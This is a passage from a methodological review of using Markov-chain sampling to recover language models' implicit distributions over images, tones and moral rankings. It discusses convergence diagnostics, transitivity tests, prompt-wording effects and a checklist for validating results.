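| Beautiful | Ornate detail | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Manipulated | Black and white | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

All four models associated glasses with intelligence and smiling with fun. All four also placed the slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for attractive, trustworthy, intelligent and hardworking faces. Cherep and colleagues call such results candidate biases that need further scrutiny. They stress that the chains show which direction a model prefers, but not where the preference comes from or whether it affects real decisions.

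The slider names are summaries too. A program matched each slider's images to a list of descriptions, and a language model wrote the final label. For the "Eyeglasses" slider, the four runner-up descriptions were stubble and three kinds of beard. "East Asian" was the second-best description of the "Smiling" slider. A preference for one end of a slider may therefore reflect several visible changes at once.

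Agreement between models varied by domain. Cherep and colleagues calculated rank correlations between each pair of models' slider values. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.69 for authenticity, from 0.30 to 0.56 for faces and physical properties, and from 0.07 to 0.30 for art. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models agree when a concept has clear visual features and use different cues when it is vague.

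Noise may partly explain the art results. The chains for Gemini and Qwen mixed so slowly that a typical art slider had only about as much information as 14 independent draws. If the true distribution along a slider were flat, the median of 14 independent draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 and would fall between 0.25 and 0.75 about 95% of the time. Of the 100 medians for these two models' art images, 95 lie in that range, so they look much like medians from models with no overall preference on any slider. The results for glasses and smiles are much more reliable because the face chains mixed better and all four models agree.

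The study has no human reference. *Gibbs Sampling with People* studied six of the same eight face concepts with people, but used a different image generator and different sliders, so the numerical results can't be compared directly. Cherep and colleagues note that people could complete the same task with the new sliders, which would allow a direct comparison.

### Do chains reveal what direct questions hide?

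Cherep and colleagues compared the chains with two baselines from the same models, rather than with human data. The baselines were the models' 1-to-10 ratings and their choices between two images. Both used sweeps, series of images in which one slider moves while the other nine stay at random settings. Cherep and colleagues found that both baselines gave flatter distributions than the chains, and they describe these flatter distributions as less informative.

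The researchers measured how concentrated each result was by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat distribution, which is larger for more concentrated results. They acknowledge that a more concentrated result need not be more accurate. Overly sharp choices also make a chain's results more concentrated.

The method of converting ratings to weights could make the ratings look flat. Suppose a model's ratings rise steadily from 4 at one end of a slider to 8 at the other. Using the ratings as weights gives a median of 0.58 and a divergence of 0.02. But the chain's target is proportional to exp(utility). If we treat the ratings as utilities and use exp(rating) as the weight, the median becomes 0.83 and the divergence 0.48. The ratings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which conversion is right.

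To turn the choices within sweeps into a distribution, Cherep and colleagues assumed that utility changes linearly along the slider, so the weight at position z is proportional to exp(βz). This form can describe a preference for either end but not for the middle. A model that chose a slight smile most often, and a blank face and a broad grin equally rarely, would get a β near zero and appear to have no preference.

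Noise also makes chains look more concentrated. When we estimate a distribution by sorting n independent draws into B bins, the divergence from a flat distribution comes out too high by about (B − 1)/(2n). The typical art slider has an estimated 14 independent draws for Gemini and 328 for Claude, so with ten bins the excess would be about 0.32 and 0.01 respectively. A chain that hardly moves would therefore seem to contain more information than one that explores properly. The sweeps avoid this problem because the researchers chose the slider positions in advance.

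Cherep and colleagues offer a more specific argument for the chains. Sweeps treat each slider separately, while a chain can reveal that a model prefers certain combinations. They found that the chains and sweeps disagreed more where the sliders were more strongly correlated in the chains (Spearman correlation 0.63, p = 0.02), as one would expect if the sweeps were missing real combinations.

For example, suppose that, for "intelligent", a model gives a weight of 8 to an adult with glasses, 2 to an adult without, and 1 each to a child with glasses and a child without. Faces with glasses have 9 of the total weight of 12, so a chain would show glasses 75% of the time. A sweep uses adults and children equally often. Glasses get 80% of the weight on adults and 50% on children, so the sweeps average 65%. Both figures are correct, but 75% describes the faces the model associates with "intelligent",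 while 65% describes the effect of glasses on a random face.

However, the correlation of 0.63 is weaker evidence than it looks. The study has 23 concepts, but a p-value of 0.02 at that correlation corresponds to about 13 data points. With 13 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Slow mixing could also produce this pattern. With only 14 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated sliders would average about 0.22 in absolute value by chance. The medians would also drift from 0.5, and so from the flat results of the sweeps. The slowest chains would then show both the strongest correlations and the largest disagreements with the sweeps, even if the model had no preference for any combination. Repeating the analysis with only the well-mixed chains from Claude and GPT-5.4 would help settle this.

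Cherep and colleagues also checked whether the recovered distributions predict a model's later choices. They predicted that the model would accept a proposal if the new slider value was at least as common in the chain as the current one. They used 50% as the chance level, which is too low when a model rejects most proposals. Gemini accepted a median of 7% of proposals for art sliders, so always predicting rejection would be right about 93% of the time.

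This limits the claim that chains uncover preferences that direct questions do not reveal. A sweep's design makes it miss combinations of sliders, even if the model's answers are honest and precise. A fairer test would have the model rate images in which all ten sliders vary at random, then fit the ratings with a statistical model that allows for combinations. Neither baseline included a prompt to describe an intelligent or attractive face in words, so it is also unclear whether the models would have stated the same associations.

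### People and GPT-4 in the same kind of chain

A reference is easier to interpret when people and the model complete the same task. *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (Huang, van Rijn and colleagues, 2024) used the same task for people and GPT-4 to study tones of voice in writing, such as "grateful" or "worried". One participant named the tone of a sentence, the next wrote a new sentence in that tone, and so on for 100 steps. This is Gibbs sampling with two variables, the sentence and its tone. GPT-4 followed the same instructions in separate chains, and people and GPT-4 each labelled 4,500 sentences.

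GPT-4's distribution of tones was quite different from the human one. Its most common tones were "excited" at 25% and "grateful" at 11%. These were also the two most common tones among humans, but at only 3% and 4%. The differences on these two tones alone mean that the total variation distance is at least 0.29. Across the most popular tones, the correlation between human and GPT-4 frequencies was 0.39.

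GPT-4's tones were also much less varied than people's. Huang and colleagues report an entropy, a measure of variety, of 5.48 bits for people and 3.10 bits for GPT-4. The unit may be wrong, because the percentages they give for GPT-4's top three tones imply an entropy of at least 3.4 bits. If the figures are in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2, people's answers were as varied as 240 equally common tones and GPT-4's as varied as 22. If they are in bits, the numbers are 45 and 9.

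Unlike the colour comparison, this study measured how reliable its results were. Frequencies from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.91 for people and 0.87 for GPT-4. Correcting for noise would raise the correlation between people and GPT-4 only from 0.39 to about 0.44, so noise does not explain most of the difference between them.

People and GPT-4 followed the same procedure, but the difference in their results may not come from what they associate with tones. The human chains passed through 955 people, and some of the variety in their answers comes from differences between them, while every GPT-4 answer came from one model. GPT-4 may also have given its most typical answer each time. If it usually writes an excited sentence when asked for one, and then labels that sentence "excited", the chain will stay at that tone for many steps.

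A second experiment avoided this problem by asking people and GPT-4 to rate how well each of 40 tones fitted each of 80 sentences, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Huang and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how similar each pair of tones was. The similarities from people and from GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.81, much higher than the correlation for the frequencies. Agreement on individual tones ranged from 0.89 for "joyful" to 0.30 for "proud". GPT-4 and people therefore largely agreed on which tones are alike, even though they used them with very different frequencies.

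## When can the recovered distribution be trusted?

Researchers can test a procedure even without a reference distribution. The chain must have converged, the model's choices must fit a single distribution, and the result must hold when the wording or method changes.

### Has the chain settled?

Cherep and colleagues report the image study's convergence separately for each type of image. The table gives the median R-hat across concepts and sliders, with the share of results above 1.1 in brackets.

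| Images | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 1.03 (16%) | 1.06 (14%) | 1.60 (94%) | 1.56 (100%) |
| Authenticity | 1.06 (15%) | 1.02 (0%) | 1.08 (35%) | 1.39 (85%) |
| Physical properties | 1.03 (5%) | 1.02 (16%) | 1.15 (61%) | 1.15 (61%) |
| Faces | 1.20 (62%) | 1.11 (49%) | 1.33 (81%) | 1.33 (90%) |

The medians for Claude and GPT-5.4 range from 1.02 to 1.20, and at most 1% of their results exceeded 1.5 for any type of image. For art, 50% of Qwen's results and 58% of Gemini's exceeded 1.5. But even Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the 1.1 threshold on about half or more of the face sliders.

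R-hat also gives a rough margin of error. Claude's median R-hat of 1.20 on faces corresponds to about 45 independent draws per slider, by the formula that links R-hat to effective sample size. If the true distribution were flat, the median of 45 draws would fall between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of cases. Claude's 0.85 for eyeglasses on "intelligent" faces is far outside that range, but its 0.35 for the "East Asian" slider on "attractive" faces is on the edge. Gemini's 0.16 on the same slider is well outside its own range of about 0.31 to 0.69.

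Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a stricter limit in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, accepting a fit of their own statistical model only if R-hat is below 1.01. None of the medians in the table meets that standard. With ten chains split in half, meeting it would take about 1,000 independent draws per slider, two to three times as many as the best-mixing chains produced.

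In the image study's random-walk version, which used bell-curve proposals, the chains mostly failed to converge. Cherep and colleagues ran it on eight face concepts with all four models. The median R-hat was above 1.5 in 20 of the 32 combinations and below 1.1 in only one. In the worst case, Gemini on "youthful", the automatic tuning had shrunk the typical step to 0.02 of the slider's range. R-hat reached 7.28, meaning the chains' averages were about seven times as spread out as the states within a chain, yet each chain would have looked stable on its own. Cherep and colleagues suggest that tuning each slider separately might help, though it would require a longer burn-in.

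A low R-hat can also come from a model with almost no preferences. GPT-5.4's authenticity chains were the only ones with no R-hat above 1.1. Their acceptance rate was 41%, and all 20 of their slider medians lie between 0.42 and 0.58. A model that picked an image at random would accept half of all proposals, and its chains would mix even better and have a flat distribution.

### Do the chains predict later choices?

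Cherep and colleagues used two checks to test how well their distributions predict later choices. The within-chain check divides a chain into consecutive blocks, estimates each slider's distribution from all blocks but one, and predicts the choices in the remaining block. The cross-chain check estimates the distribution from nine chains and predicts the choices in the tenth.

A stuck chain easily passes the within-chain check. Suppose ten chains each stay at a different point on a slider and reject every proposal. Each chain's own states form a narrow peak, so the within-chain check correctly predicts nearly every rejection. The pooled states of the other nine chains form an almost flat distribution, so the cross-chain check predicts about half of the choices correctly at best. The cross-chain check is therefore more useful, especially if researchers score accepted and rejected proposals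 separately so that frequent rejections don't inflate the result.

### Do the choices fit one distribution?

A chain can settle even if no distribution fits the model's choices. The Barker rule requires the odds for any three colours A, B and C to multiply, which a researcher can test with the equation

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C)

The probabilities come from asking about each pair many times. With 40 answers per pair, chance alone can make one side about three times the other, so the test needs many triples or many repetitions.

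Researchers more often test weaker conditions that the Barker rule also implies. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) defines one of the least restrictive, which is that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), JEV, a system that the paper compares with language models, satisfied the weak condition in 98% of cases and the strong one in 80%. A chain needs a judge that gets both the order of the items and the distances between them right, and a judge with these results is mostly right about the order but less reliable about the distances.

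Most statistical tests assume transitivity unless the data contradict it, so finding no violations in a small sample is weak evidence that the choices are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* proposes a test meant to confirm transitivity instead.

In a chain, the answers to a repeated question should vary whenever two items are similarly probable, so 95% agreement on nearly every pair would suggest that the choices are too sharp. Research on rankings repeats questions for a different purpose, and high agreement is a sensible standard there. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which has models choose between films, presents the same pair ten times at a temperature of 0 and requires at least 95% agreement on average.

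### Transitivity in moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt described violations of two of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and asked which was morally worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They turned reasoning off and read the choice probabilities from the first token, so sampling noise does not affect the results.

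In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. If the preference on each pair were random, this would happen in about one set in 400, so the choices had structure. Only eight sets both fitted a single ranking and had a choice with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings, with the model drawing a ranking for each question and following it. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. Choices that follow the Barker rule always pass, because one can reproduce them by adding random noise to each item's score and ranking the totals. The choices in the other 47 sets therefore did not follow the Barker rule, though the test result does not show how far they departed from it.

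Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the most serious violation to the second least serious.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. A chain with randomly ordered options also averages over order, so it can appear more coherent than the underlying choices. It is safer to test each order separately before pooling them.

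### Several orderings in one model

A model's choices can be inconsistent overall even if each one follows a consistent ranking. If a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. Chawla and colleagues looked for such mixtures of rankings in seven open-weight models. They used four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in a self-driving-car dilemma, US cities ranked by population and isotopes ranked by half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders.

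The first test was whether any single scale with random noise could explain the choices. Even with wording and order fixed, choices in all 28 combinations of model and task violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the noise model predicted. The excess, measured as an average shortfall in choice probability, ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The product rule above also failed in all 28 combinations.

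Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings, each following the Barker rule apart from some random answers. The effective number of orderings, which counts each by its weight, ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Some orderings seem to reflect factual confusions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings and 41st in its main one.

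Mixtures do not explain all the inconsistency. On the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering but had a larger excess (0.033) than GPT-OSS 20B (0.026), which needed almost four.

A mixture can predict choices better than a single ordering without fitting them exactly, so these results may be consistent with the moral-values study, in which most sets fitted no mixture. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to counts pooled over wordings and orders. In the moral-values study, that kind of pooling made mixtures appear to fit, so some of the orderings in their mixtures may reflect differences between prompts.

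### What does a mixture do to a pairwise chain?

Suppose a model takes "strawberry" to mean a ripe fruit in half of its answers and an unripe one in the other half, and follows the Barker rule each time.

| | Red | Pink | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Unripe | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Pairwise chain | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The model chooses red over pink with probability 0.81 when answering about ripe fruit and 0.05 when answering about unripe fruit, which averages 0.43. It chooses green over pink with the same average probability. Pink therefore wins most of its comparisons and becomes the most common colour in the chain, although it is the least common when the distributions for ripe and unripe fruit are averaged.

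A transitivity test would not reveal this error, because the averaged odds still multiply correctly. If the model drew one colour per call, direct prompting would give the average distribution, so disagreement between the two methods would be a warning. Asking about "a ripe strawberry" would remove the ambiguity.

### Does the result survive a change of wording or method?

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on a curve and asked for its values elsewhere. In one experiment, they gave two points and named the type of curve, then collected 50 completions per condition from each of six models. A warning that many curves would fit the points made the answers more varied, while an irrelevant warning about describing food changed them little. In another experiment, naming the wrong type of curve pulled the predictions away from the true curve.

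Lei and Cooper's results also depended on whether they asked for one value per call or the whole list at once. The lists formed more coherent curves but fitted the given points less closely, and the warning affected them less. Farmer, Kochar and Lee similarly found that the way models revised stated probabilities after seeing evidence varied with the prompt and with how the researchers extracted the probabilities (*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, 2026).

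A researcher can test a recovered distribution by running two wordings of the prompt twice each and comparing the distance between wordings with the distance between repeats. If the wordings differ more than the repeats do, it is better to report their distributions separately, because an average may describe neither.

A second method is most informative if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. A pairwise chain and a fill-in Gibbs chain can both exaggerate peaks, so their agreement on a typical colour is reassuring, but if both give a narrow spread, the model's actual distribution may still be wider.

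Comparisons between methods can depend on the answer format. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions and in dilemmas. When both formats forced a choice, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" or "depends" and the researchers excluded those answers. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

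### Refusals and random answers

Models in that study gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, so forced choices can hide a great deal of indifference. Indifference is harmless if the two items are equally probable, since the Barker rule then selects each half the time. It is a problem when a model answers at random instead of judging. Chawla and colleagues allow for this in their mixtures because models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases and may say they are picking randomly.

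Even occasional random answers can badly distort the distribution a chain recovers. Suppose strawberry colours fill 2% of the colour space and the model always prefers them to other colours, except that it answers at random in one query out of five. The model then chooses the other colour in 10% of comparisons with a strawberry colour. Because there are 49 times as many other colours, the chain would spend only about 16% of its time on strawberry colours.

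If the model gives no usable answer, the program can count the current colour again. This slows the chain but doesn't change its stationary distribution if the chance of refusal is the same whichever of the two colours is current. If the model refuses every comparison involving certain items, the chain never reaches them. In direct sampling, counting refusals as "no" underrepresents the items the model tends to refuse.

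### Unfamiliar concepts and awkward formats

Every method returns some distribution, even for a concept the model has not learned. Three of the seven models produced a single ordering for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may produce one uninformative ranking. Researchers can check for this by repeating the procedure with an invented word. Peaks that appear in both results probably come from the wording, the stimuli or the model's general biases.

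Some concepts may also be impossible to depict with the available stimuli. Cherep and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on ten descriptions of people to test which faces their sliders could produce. Another model classified the chosen images as matching the description every time for eight of the ten, but only 20% of the time for "hispanic person" and never for "elderly person". The absence of elderly faces from a model's results for "trustworthy" is therefore not evidence of how strongly the model associates them with trustworthiness.

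A model may misread numbers such as colour codes, so researchers need to check for this separately. They can ask the model to name the colours that some codes represent, or show it colour tiles instead. Formatting can also add variation that looks like uncertainty. Lei and Cooper therefore asked the model to use the same number of decimal places as their examples, and marked any reply they could not read as a number as invalid.

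The choice of scale affects the recovered distribution even if the model reads every number correctly. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of any two squares up to 10 centimetres wide. If the chain draws candidate widths uniformly, half of the squares in the recovered distribution will be less than 5 centimetres wide. If it draws candidate areas uniformly, half will be less than 7.1 centimetres wide. The model chooses the same way in both cases, so a recovered distribution is meaningful only relative to the scale used.

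### Checks in order

1. Confirm that the model can read the stimuli and that the stimuli can show the concept.
2. Ask about 30 pairs, arranged as ten triples, 20 times in each order. This takes 1,200 queries and reveals fixed answers, position effects and refusals.
3. Test whether the odds multiply within each triple, separately for each order. For a fill-in Gibbs chain, test whether the conditional distributions are compatible instead.
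4. Run at least four chains from widely separated starting points, and calculate R-hat and effective sample size for every feature. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since fixed answers can pass the starting-value test that Cui and Yu propose.
5. Predict each chain's choices from the other chains, scoring acceptances and rejections separately.
6. Repeat the procedure with an invented concept.
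7. Repeat it with another wording and another method, and compare the differences with those between identical runs.

Direct prompts and acceptance judgements also need checks 1, 6 and 7, and a version of check 2 that repeats the same direct prompt or the same yes-or-no questions about the same items. Checks 3 to 5 apply only to chains.
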